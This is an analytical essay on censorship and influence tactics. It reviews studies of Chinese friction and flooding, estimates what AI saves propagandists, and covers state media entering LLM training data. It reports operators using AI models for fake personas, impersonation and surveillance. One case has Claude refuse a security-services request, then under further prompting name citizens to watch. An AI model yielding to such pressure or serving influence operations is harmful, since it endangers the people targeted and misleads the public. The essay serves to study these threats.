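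An operator's options also depend on control over the platform. A government that can delete posts can remove the most dangerous ones and cover the rest with cheerful material. An operator without that power can still buy accounts and flood a hashtag during a protest, as the unknown attacker did in Moscow. But this works best for a day or two and on pages that show the newest posts first.

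## Do friction and flooding change what people read, say and believe?

An operator can keep using a tactic for years even if it doesn't work. The propaganda office in Zhanggong collected thousands of its commenters' posts, but that doesn't show that anybody read them. To measure an effect, researchers have to compare people who faced a lot of friction or flooding with similar people who faced less. Governments rarely help with this, so researchers have mostly relied on chance differences in exposure, such as those that arise when censors take the weekend off. The resulting evidence is fairly good for friction but much more limited for flooding.

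### When the censors go home

Between March 2011 and July 2013, 120 Tibetans in China set themselves on fire, many in protest against Chinese rule. Each event set off a burst of posts on Chinese social media, and censors deleted about 80% of the posts. Roberts asked whether faster censorship reduced discussion. In data from another study, posts written on a Friday were most likely to disappear that day and next most likely to on Monday, which suggests that few censors work at weekends. The self-immolations were equally common on every day of the week. If friction works, those at weekends, when censorship was probably slower, should have led to more posts.

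Self-immolations on weekends led to significantly more posts than those on weekdays, even after Roberts adjusted for the person's age, whether they were a monk and how long it had been since the last self-immolation. She collected a random sample of posts before the censors could delete them. Otherwise, weekday bursts would have looked smaller simply because more of their posts were missing. Her explanation is that a post that stays up longer reaches more people, and some of them write posts of their own.

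However, she didn't observe how quickly censors deleted these posts. Her adjustments also don't rule out that people post more about everything at weekends, when they have more free time.

Roberts found the same pattern in two other sets of protests. In July 2012, residents of Shifang protested against a copper smelter, and residents of Qidong protested against a waste-water pipeline. Censors deleted posts about these protests sooner in some parts of the country than in others. Among cities that produced the same number of posts one day, those where censors had deleted a larger share produced fewer the next day. In September 2012, during protests against Japan, there was less discussion on websites that deleted more of it, and it faded sooner. The comparison between cities is more convincing because it adjusts for lasting differences between them. The comparison between websites covers only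 12, which may differ in many ways besides how much they delete.

Fear of deletions is a less likely explanation for why people stopped posting, because the bloggers Roberts followed didn't change the subject or criticise the government less after censors deleted one of their posts. However, people who write posts that censors want to delete may be braver than most.

### Free access to blocked news

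If friction keeps people away from information, removing it should bring them back. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already had software for getting round the Great Firewall and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

| | No free software | Free software for 18 months |
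|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 185 students | 313 students |
| Encouragement to read foreign news | 328 students | 650 students |

The encouragement lasted four months. In the first two, students received newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. In the last two, students could take four quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer. They could find the answers on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

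Free access alone led few students to read foreign news regularly. The software took less than a minute to set up, but only 55% of the students who received it without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Among students who used the software actively but had no encouragement, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. They don't seem to have been afraid of being watched, since most users looked at pornography with the software even though the researchers had told students that it logged their activity.

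The newsletters had little effect, but the quizzes led students to read more. While the quizzes were running, encouraged students who had activated the software spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, when encouraged students spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the others, counting everyone with free software. That isn't much, although Chen and Yang point out that the paper's paying US subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. When the free access ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep it.

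What the students read also made them more pessimistic about China's economy and less satisfied with its government. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile on Chen and Yang's combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the study, reports that newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad.

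Students didn't start reading blocked news once it was easy to reach, yet many people left Google when the government slowed it down. The simplest version of the theory that censorship works like a tax explains only the second result. Both make sense if friction also shapes what people want. A student who had never read a foreign newspaper didn't know what she was missing, unlike someone who used Gmail every day. Chen and Yang think this is an important reason for the students' lack of interest, because students who had spent some time reading the New York Times trusted foreign news more and would pay more for access to it. The biggest effect of friction may therefore build up over years, and an experiment that removes it for a few weeks could easily miss it.

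Yang draws a practical lesson in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019): "We need to tell people where to look." But the newsletters did tell students where to look, and few of them looked until they could earn money by doing so. The newsletters may still have made students more responsive to the quizzes, since every encouraged student received them first.

Reading blocked news had only a small effect on other people. If a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of how news spreads between students. They estimate that giving many more students free access would do little to weaken the censorship, but that giving all of them both access and encouragement would eventually inform the whole student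 population.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on friction, at least for people like the participants. They were elite students, probably better with technology than most Chinese people and possibly more curious. About a quarter dropped out before the last survey, though at similar rates in every group. The researchers couldn't see what students read on Chinese websites, so they relied on surveys to judge whether foreign news replaced any of that reading.

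### The day China blocked Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to study the effects of sudden friction. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China that September and October. The average number of people posting each day in this sample fell 47%, from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it.

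So the block drove away almost half of Instagram's users, a large effect for an obstacle that people could get round with an app. The rest stayed, though many of them first had to find an app that gets round the firewall. One of these, VPN Express, rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, though the figure depends on rough guesses about how many had used it before.

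These people could now also reach everything else the firewall blocked. The number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose too, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect", in which people who wanted to keep using Instagram came across political material. It differs from the Streisand effect because the block didn't make anybody more interested in Instagram. Almost 80% of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport.

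Some of them did become interested in politics. Hobbs and Roberts checked when the people tweeting in Chinese about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, who died in 2017, had joined Twitter. About three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week in 2014. About six times as many people as usual had signed up that week, so each new user was only about half as likely as a typical one to tweet about Liu.

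The block on Instagram is much more likely than the protests to have caused the rush to Twitter. The protests began on 26 September, but Twitter use in mainland China didn't jump until the 29th. It didn't jump in Hong Kong, where people had even more reason to follow the protests but could still use Instagram. The data are weaker, because only about 2 or 3% of tweets carry a location and the researchers assumed the share was similar on Instagram. People who tag their location may also be unusual, and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China.

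It's also hard to say how often this would happen. Instagram had no close Chinese substitute, and the government didn't punish people for using VPNs. Within a few months VPNs became harder to use in China, so some of the newcomers probably lost access again.

### What happens to articles that every newspaper prints

Roberts also ran the best available test of flooding. Chinese propaganda officials often have many newspapers print the same article, and she tested whether this made other people more likely to repeat it. She collected 82,972 articles that 17 provincial newspapers published in 2012 and selected 1,450 that were typical of the themes the government was promoting. For each one, she counted how many newspapers printed nearly the same text. Articles about official ideology or corruption appeared in about ten newspapers on average, while entertainment stories rarely appeared in more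 than one.

She then searched Google for ten random 15-character strings from each article. Among articles on the same theme, those that more newspapers had printed appeared more often online. Going from 10 newspapers to 11 was associated with about 83 more results on Sina, a large Chinese website that hosts blogs, and about 21 more on Blogspot, which China blocks. Roberts argues that government commenters had little reason to post on Blogspot, so ordinary people must have been copying the articles.

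This test has several problems. Newspapers and bloggers may both pick up an article because the news in it is important. An eleventh newspaper also puts the article on its own website, which adds to the results even if no blogger picks it up. The numbers also don't quite fit together. Roberts reports only 45 more results on Google as a whole, although that total should include the 83 on Sina. Both figures could be right only if wider printing made an article rarer on the rest of the web, which is hard to believe when it became more common on Blogspot.

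Even if the numbers were exact, they would show that repetition helps text spread, not that it buries other text. Showing displacement would require adding unrelated or friendly posts to some people's feeds at random and checking whether those people read less about the target subject. Roberts didn't do this, and neither did King and colleagues or the Clemson team. The Twitter records from Moscow in 2011 come closer because they show fake tweets filling the search results for protest hashtags, but they don't show what users did next. Some may have given up, and others may have switched hashtags or phoned a friend.

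### Volume as a kind of persuasion

Posting in volume may also change beliefs. In many experiments, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. An operator who keeps repeating a claim may therefore convince people without giving them a reason to believe it.

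A large number of posts can also make a view look popular. Roberts notes that governments usually hide that they pay for posts because they want it to look as if "everyone" agrees with them. Deleting posts about a protest can make even people who know about it think it has little support, since nobody online may seem to be talking about it.

In the fertiliser town, the stadium posts don't repeat any claim about the accident, so the illusory truth effect can't explain how they would protect the district. But they might mislead residents about one another. Suppose a woman who blames the district sees her neighbours posting about football and the fire crew, concludes that they have moved on, and skips the public meeting about the accident. She still blames the district but now thinks fewer other people do. A persuasion test could detect that change if it asked about her neighbours' views as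 well as her own.

On this view, persuasion tests measure how much a message persuades the people who read it, and flooding tests measure which messages people read, so the two cover different parts of one process. Friction is also part of that process, since the Beijing students' views changed once they read what the firewall had kept from them.

The explanations make different predictions. If a flood works only by taking up space, it shouldn't matter what the posts say, as long as people look at them. If it works by repetition, it should work best when all the posts make the same claim. If it works by creating apparent agreement, its effect should depend more on how many people seem to be speaking than on how many posts they write. Roberts's newspaper test can't separate these explanations, because the articles took up space, made the same claims and came from many sources.

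### Why burying a message may be more dependable than denying it

Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, give a theoretical reason to expect distraction to work where argument fails. In their model, a sender who may know some fact θ about the world sends a signal about it. A moderator then passes on the signal, an altered version of it, or a different message entirely. A receiver who doesn't know θ sees only the moderator's message and chooses an action. The outcome is how likely the receiver is to take each action for each possible value of θ.

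The moderator is usually a platform or a censor. But Kominers and Shapiro also treat a politician who "floods the zone" as a moderator, because the flood changes which messages people see.

They call a moderator's change to the outcome robust if the receiver couldn't undo it by responding differently to the new messages. Their main result, which follows from work by the statistician David Blackwell in the 1950s, is that a moderator can make a robust change only by removing information about θ. In their terms, a policy preserves the information if some rule, possibly a random one, turns the new messages back into messages with the same probabilities as the originals for every value of θ. The rule can't depend on θ, because the receiver doesn't know θ.

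In the fertiliser town, θ is whether the district skipped the inspections. Suppose residents think that it is equally likely to have skipped them or carried them out, and that the inspector's report settles the question. Everyone who sees the report is right. If the district posts that the report is wrong, residents who distrust the district can ignore the post and still be right, so the denial hasn't removed any information. But suppose that stadium posts crowd out the report for 80% of residents, whatever the report says. The other 20% are right, and those who missed it have to guess, so on average

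0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

of residents are right. Being sceptical doesn't help the people who saw only the stadium.

The calculation assumes that the district floods residents with stadium posts whatever the report contains. If it does this only when it has something to hide, a resident who knows that can infer from the posts that it is hiding something, so the flood hasn't removed the information.

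The result also depends on the untested assumption that the flood crowds out the report. Kominers and Shapiro assume that people's attention is limited and that the politician's messages attract it. They acknowledge that their model doesn't explain what kind of content attracts attention, so it can't fill the gap left by Roberts's newspaper test. The flood also has to cover every source, because the information is still available if residents can read the report on another platform or a neighbour posts a summary that gets through.

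"Robust" is a demanding standard too, because the policy must work however the receiver responds. An argument that fails this test may still convince many people, as the persuasion experiments show. The theorem implies only that arguments depend on people's trust in a way that burying information doesn't.

### When the tactics fail

Friction works badly when people notice it. Roberts showed students in China a page of links to blog posts on subjects such as protests in Hong Kong. For some students, the first post they chose on a randomly selected subject led to the error page that Chinese websites show in place of a deleted post. These students were more likely than the others to choose another post on the same subject next. They also became more likely to say that the government should censor less.

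The effect was strongest among students who recognised the error page as a sign of censorship, and statistically insignificant among those who blamed a technical fault or thought the blogger had removed the post. So it probably wasn't only that students tried again because they hadn't yet read anything on the subject. Similarly, when China blocked The Economist in April 2016 over its coverage of the country's leaders, students in Chen and Yang's study who realised it was blocked spent significantly more time reading it.

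Friction also fails when people badly want to know something, as many did after the Tianjin explosion. But wanting to know may not be enough if they don't know where to look. The encouraged students in Beijing, who already knew where to find news that Chinese media left out, spent 157% more time than usual on the New York Times in the week when the Panama Papers revealed the offshore finances of politicians around the world. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they read the site for about nine minutes on average, according to the American Economic Association, while students who had the same software but no encouragement read it for about two.

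Disagreement among officials weakens both friction and flooding. Roberts found that censors deleted posts about the Tibetan self-immolations on every website, but some websites left up most posts about the anti-Japanese protests, and people discussed those protests much more. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, since the anti-Japanese protests took place in more than 200 cities and would have attracted more discussion anyway. Newspapers didn't all follow the central government's line either. The one in Chongqing often printed the shared articles about a territorial dispute with Japan but relatively few about the president's economic doctrine.

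In ordinary times, only a small and unusual group of people gets past friction. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a summary of her talk, most Chinese VPN users are 35 or younger, and they tend to have degrees, speak English and follow international politics. The firewall also makes these people easier for the government to identify.

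There is much less evidence about when flooding fails. If Kominers and Shapiro are right, flooding should fail when readers have another source or are willing to search past the flood. It should also fail when a platform pushes the flood down the page, as Twitter's default search partly did in Moscow.

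## Which costs does AI lower for each tactic?

A tactic that works may still be too expensive to use. If each post cost a dollar, few operators would try flooding, even if it buried a story well. AI makes text almost free, but how much an operator saves depends on how much they were spending on text and whether someone still has to check it.

The cost of an operation has roughly five parts:

total cost = writing + accounts + getting seen + supervision + expected loss from detection.

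The cost of writing includes making images and video. The cost of accounts includes fake websites and the work of making the accounts and websites look genuine. The cost of getting seen is the money spent on advertisements, influencers or airtime. Supervision is the time people spend choosing subjects, checking drafts and coordinating accounts. The expected loss from detection is the chance that an account is removed, multiplied by the cost of replacing it. An account that cost 10 cents and has a 50% chance of removal adds 5 cents to the expected loss. If its owner has spent $2,000 building up a following, the same chance adds $1,000.

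### Musser's estimate from 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a language model would save a propagandist on writing short posts. He worked out the cost of human writers from job advertisements and news reports about Russian troll farms, which put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

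He then imagined a team in which a model drafts posts and a person approves or rejects each one. The team is cheaper than a human writer if

(*W* ÷ *aL* + *c*) ÷ *p* < *W* ÷ *L*,

where *W* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *a* is how many times faster it is to check a draft than to write a post, *c* is the price of generating a draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable.

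Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and in that time can either write 10 posts or check 50 AI-generated drafts. A post written by hand costs 50 cents. A draft costs 10 cents to check and, say, 1 cent to generate. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 22 cents, so the model saves money. If only one draft in five is usable, each usable post costs 55 cents, so writing by hand is cheaper.

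Musser was unsure of the true values, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. On average, using a model saved money once at least 25% of its drafts were usable, although estimates of this threshold ranged from 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable drafts would cut writing costs by about two-thirds and save around $3 million on 10 million tweets, but that saving is very uncertain, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

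He also asked whether developers could deter propagandists by monitoring their models and banning offenders. He assumed that getting back in after a ban would take half an hour to two hours of a worker's time and cost $6.84 on average. Monitoring made little difference if the developer had less than a 0.1% chance of detecting misuse in each output. The chance had to be about 4% before an operator who could use 75% of the model's drafts would go back to human writers.

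Monitoring a model only works if human writers are the operator's next best option. Usually the operator can download an open model, which nobody monitors. Musser found that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign if the open model produced usable drafts 90% as often as the monitored one.

Nearly all of his wage evidence is Russian. He was somewhat reassured that his average of 44 cents was close to the $0.50 a post that Chinese commenters supposedly earned, but the match is an accident, because the rumoured rate was 50 Chinese cents, or about 8 US cents.

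### What has changed since 2023

Models have become far cheaper to use. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens in Musser's analysis. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed a discounted rate of $0.25 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

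In Musser's setup, where a person checks a model's drafts, the model's price has little effect on the cost of a usable post. With his average values and 75% of drafts usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents. It would still cost about 12 cents if the model were free, because nearly all the money pays the person who checks the drafts.

The big saving comes from not having a person review each post. A 60-token post costs about a quarter of a cent to generate even with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most expensive general models on OpenAI's list, and far less with a cheap one. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need human review, but that full automation might already be workable for distraction, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

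Banned operators also have many other models to choose from. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted the claim in 9% of its responses, while Ministral 14B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in about 91%. By Musser's reasoning, an operator who can get equally good drafts from an unmonitored model will switch as soon as monitoring adds any cost.

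However, a banned operator can lose more than the time it takes to open a new account. A developer that catches an operation can tell social media platforms what to look for, so the operator may also lose its fake accounts, a loss that Musser's $6.84 figure doesn't include. Anthropic shares such information with platforms, and found one Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

Cheaper writing benefits some operators more than others. Musser expected private firms to be more eager to cut costs than government offices, some of which may be rewarded for employing more people. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the company Alethea, told Axios that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

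### Writing 448 million posts

King and colleagues' estimate for China gives a sense of scale. If each of the 448 million posts is 60 tokens long, a model has to write

448 million × 60 ≈ 27 billion tokens,

which would cost about $27,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. At the rumoured 8 cents a post, people would cost about $36 million. The rumour proved false, so the $36 million is only a yardstick. Musser's 44 cents would make it almost $200 million.

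At OpenAI's prices, the same posts would cost about $6,700 with GPT-6 Luna or $1.1 million with GPT-6.2 Astra. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, they would cost about $18,000 at the off-peak rate in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. These figures exclude the operator's instructions, which add little if one request produces dozens of posts. They also exclude any hidden reasoning, which could multiply the cost, although simple posts, such as cheerful ones about a motorway, don't need much of it.

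Generating the estimated 154,000 posts from Zhanggong district in a year with AI would cost about $9 at $1 per million tokens. But the district would save money only if it also employed fewer civil servants.

An outsider who wanted to post as much as the Chinese government would have other bills. The table gives rough estimates.

| Cost | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 tokens a post at $1 per million | $27,000 |
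| Accounts | 17 posts per account, 10 cents per account | $2.6 million |
| Getting seen | 10 real views per post at $5 per thousand | $22 million |
| Supervision, if people check every post | 9 cents a post, Musser's average for checking a draft | $40 million |
| Supervision, if people check one post in 100 | 9 cents for each post checked | $0.4 million |
| Expected loss from detection | Half the accounts need replacing once | $1.3 million |

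The figure of 17 posts per account comes from the flood of Moscow hashtags in 2011. The 10 cents is the average price of getting past X's phone check, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), which reports a study by Cambridge researchers of the market for fake accounts. The same check costs 8 cents on Facebook and $1.02 on WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post. Even so, the accounts in the table cost about 100 times as much as the writing, and they would have no history or followers.

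AI doesn't lower the price of the phone numbers used to register fake accounts. The University of Cambridge reports that fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because of the price of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The number of accounts lost to detection also depends on the platform. In a 2024 experiment by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, X removed half of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified. The Chinese government avoids most of these expenses and losses at home because it can tell Chinese platforms not to act against its commenters.

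The price of views is only an illustration, but real attention would probably be one of the largest costs on any reasonable assumption. Fake attention is much cheaper. COTSI's *Methodology*, from the Cambridge team's index of the market, says €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Fake views help reach real people only if they lead the platform to show them the post. A comment costs 50 times as much as a like, perhaps because somebody has to write it, so AI might lower the price of comments most.

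Checking every post is the largest cost, higher than the rumoured price of writing them. An operator who can tolerate a few absurd or embarrassing posts avoids nearly all of that cost, and so saves much more by using AI than one who can't.

### What operators gained from AI

The best field study of these costs, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that helped spread the invented story about the Zelenskys' yachts. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date of the change is known because the published text contained traces of the model's instructions.

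The researchers compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change. The site's daily output was 2.4 times as high afterwards as in the busier part of the earlier period. Its articles covered a wider mix of subjects, with more about guns, crime and international news. The average article's score on a standard measure of variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this measures the mix of topics within an article rather than across the site. The site's wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. Some of the change in subjects may have come from the Hamas attack on Israel that October, although coverage of guns and crime still increased after the researchers adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

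To see whether quality had suffered, the team had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The study shows that an operator can publish more with AI without an obvious loss of quality. The model seems to have saved editorial labour by giving mainstream articles the slant the operators wanted and scoring articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish. The study doesn't show that AI replaced expensive writers, because DC Weekly had been copying other people's work for almost nothing. The operators' spending is unknown, and they may have made other changes at the same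 time, such as hiring staff. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site that December, but near-identical sites appeared within months, so the operators probably lost little by being detected.

One case from Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how little labour some operators now need. In Bangladesh, one person ran a fake Bengali news operation that rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, generating at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned the material into videos and scheduled them for publication. Videos matching its output appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign that they spread further.

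Changing accounts was probably one of this operator's more time-consuming tasks. If each replacement took half an hour to two hours, as Musser assumes, 28 replacements would have taken 14 to 56 hours. That is a lot for someone working alone, though some of the changes were meant to get around usage limits rather than to avoid detection.

In Kenya, another lone operator ordered tweets in batches of 50 and asked for them to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator also used this method to advertise shops. At Musser's rates, a person would need between two and ten hours to write 50 tweets by hand, so AI saved time on each batch. But Anthropic concluded that the campaign never reached beyond its own fake accounts and local influencers.

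Iran's operations during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel were much bigger. Quelle and colleagues write that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated military capabilities. Before AI, faking convincing footage of a missile strike would have taken specialists and time, which are both scarce in a war. An official at one Iranian propaganda body also used Claude for messages that falsely attributed claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

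The Iranian operators Anthropic caught used Claude in six languages and planned to work in 20, so AI probably saved them a lot on translators. They still relied on people and paid distribution. One operator ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged reports from the security services, and paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

### Can AI agents supervise each other?

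If writing takes almost no effort but checking takes a lot, operators have good reason to automate the checking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that this is becoming possible. They describe "swarms" of AI agents with separate personas and memories that would coordinate, adapt to replies and test which messages work. One operator could run thousands of agents, although people would still steer the swarm in the near term.

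AI agents could greatly reduce the labor cost of managing fake accounts. If one person can manage 20 accounts, a network of 1,000 needs 50 people, who would cost about $547,000 a year at the middle of Musser's wage range. If agents let one person manage all 1,000, the labor cost would fall to about $11,000 a year.

Schroeder and colleagues' policy paper doesn't measure any such saving, but some of Anthropic's cases suggest there is one. One operator with links to the government of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake accounts alongside four other projects, including a fake human rights organisation. The operator used a file of standing instructions to give Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. In an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement, several people shared an AI agent that stored lists of approved sources and banned words. The agent could keep producing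 material without anyone directing each session.

Even that operation had a committee that approved content and reviewers who reported to managers. The agents had taken over routine coordination, but people still decided what was acceptable. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator used Claude to supervise people instead of other agents. Claude graded his staff's articles for political loyalty and recommended whom to dismiss.

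Using AI to coordinate accounts can also make them easier to detect, because shared instructions tend to produce the same mistakes across accounts. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which helped Anthropic identify them as a network. A human editor might have spaced the articles out. Better agents may avoid such mistakes, but the operator has to trust them to do so on every account.

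Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms can't improve without measurable feedback. Feedback requires an audience, and most operations hardly have one. Suppose a swarm is testing two messages, one that gets likes from 1.5% of viewers and another that gets them from only 1%. It needs about 7,700 views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An operator with a large following could get those views in an afternoon, but a swarm whose posts get two views apiece would have to publish nearly 3,900 posts for each message.

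The paper attributes the weak results of Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 to human labour, blunt messages and slow learning. It also notes that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content, which suggests that distribution was at least as big a problem. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the agency's peak output at almost 1,000 pieces a week from a team of 400. That is only two or three per person, so either the count leaves out a lot or the team spent little of its time writing.

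The claim that agents reduce the need for supervision is fairly convincing for scheduling posts and keeping personas consistent. There is much less evidence that operators can let agents decide what to say, or that a swarm of agents can learn on its own to attract a new audience.

### The saving for each tactic

For persuasion, AI cuts the cost of conversation most. A person can argue properly with only a few people at once. Seven 300-word replies from GPT-6.2 Astra come to about 2,800 output tokens, or 11 cents. But AI makes it only slightly easier to get a stranger to start talking or to build an account that people trust. The operation aligned with the Iranian exiles avoided this problem by impersonating someone people already trusted. It had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. Such an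 operation also has to supervise its agents closely, because one strange reply could expose the deception.

Distraction needs far less checking, so an operator can automate nearly all of the production. In the fertiliser town, the district's 1,200 posts about the stadium and the fire crews would cost about 7 cents to generate at $1 per million tokens. The district would still have to notice the anger in time, choose a subject that residents care about, and get the posts in front of them.

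Flooding was cheap before AI. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts share one message that a person wrote. Musser mentions accounts linked to Egypt and Saudi Arabia that automatically posted passages from the Quran. A model saves almost nothing on writing compared with these methods, but it can vary the wording of each post. Investigators and platforms often find fake accounts by looking for repeated text, so AI may save a flooding operation more on replacing accounts than on writing. It does little to lower the price of each new account or to get around a platform's limits on how often an account can post.

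A government using AI for friction needs a model that can read posts. At 60 tokens a post, King and colleagues' figure of 80 billion posts a year on Chinese commercial sites comes to about 4.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash could read them all once for about $1.1 million at its off-peak price, excluding the cost of processing instructions and writing verdicts. The Chinese offices involved in internet censorship spend about $6.6 billion a year, though only part of that pays for people to read posts. China-based operators in Anthropic's report were already using Claude to score articles and posts for political sensitivity. AI doesn't reduce the harm to businesses when a government blocks foreign websites, or make companies more willing to cooperate.

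Operators who don't control a platform can try to get it to remove their opponents' posts. One China-based operator planned to have many accounts report journalists from the Uyghur diaspora for supposed violations, and an Iranian unit had Claude build software for mass reporting on Telegram. The software takes little effort to build with AI, but the operator also needs accounts, and the platform has to accept the complaints.

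Spreading fear requires finding people to threaten, and AI can replace a large staff in that work. Anthropic describes how a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups went from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build most of a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not shut it down.

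Carrying out a threat costs about as much as before, because the state still needs officers to summon people and prisons to hold them. According to Roberts, the Chinese authorities use fear mostly on prominent critics, but cheap surveillance could extend it to other people. In another of Anthropic's Chinese cases, Claude first refused to write a report for the security services, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to question, watch or stop from petitioning the government.

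## Flooding chatbots, search engines, moderators and fact-checkers

In the estimate of what an outsider would pay to post as much as the Chinese government does, getting real people to view the posts costs about 800 times as much as writing them. An operator can avoid much of the expense of getting views by flooding the people and systems that sort information for everyone else. Search engines and chatbots select pages, moderators decide which posts stay up, fact-checkers choose which rumours to investigate, and officials read submissions to public consultations. A post that no member of the public sees can still take up a moderator's time or be used in a chatbot's answer.

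In the fertiliser town, for example, the district's forty websites could matter even if nobody visited them. A resident who asks a chatbot why the tank burst gets one answer, perhaps based on five web pages. Suppose three pages mention the skipped inspections and the district has published 400 articles that don't. If the chatbot's search tool picked five of these pages at random, it would have less than a 4% chance of including any of the three. But real search tools rank pages, and a good one might put all three first. The 400 articles would then achieve nothing.

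The district's articles could also affect the chatbot's answers by becoming part of its training data, since developers train models on huge collections of web pages. A retrieved page can change a chatbot's answer within hours, but the effect ends when the page disappears or better ones outrank it. Training data affects only models trained later, but its effect is much harder to remove.

### State media in training data

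The best evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, including Roberts, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*. The team started with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that the team had traced to government scripts, and the rest came from an app that teaches President Xi's ideas.

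The team searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for Chinese documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. It found about 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

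Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had apparently spread to other parts of the web. This fits Roberts's earlier finding that articles printed by more newspapers appeared more often elsewhere online. A flood meant for newspaper readers can end up in training data even if nobody planned it.

Companies don't reveal exactly what they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

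To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics, and a third received random Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two copies' answers also became more favourable, but less so. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the first copy's answer was that China was a democracy.

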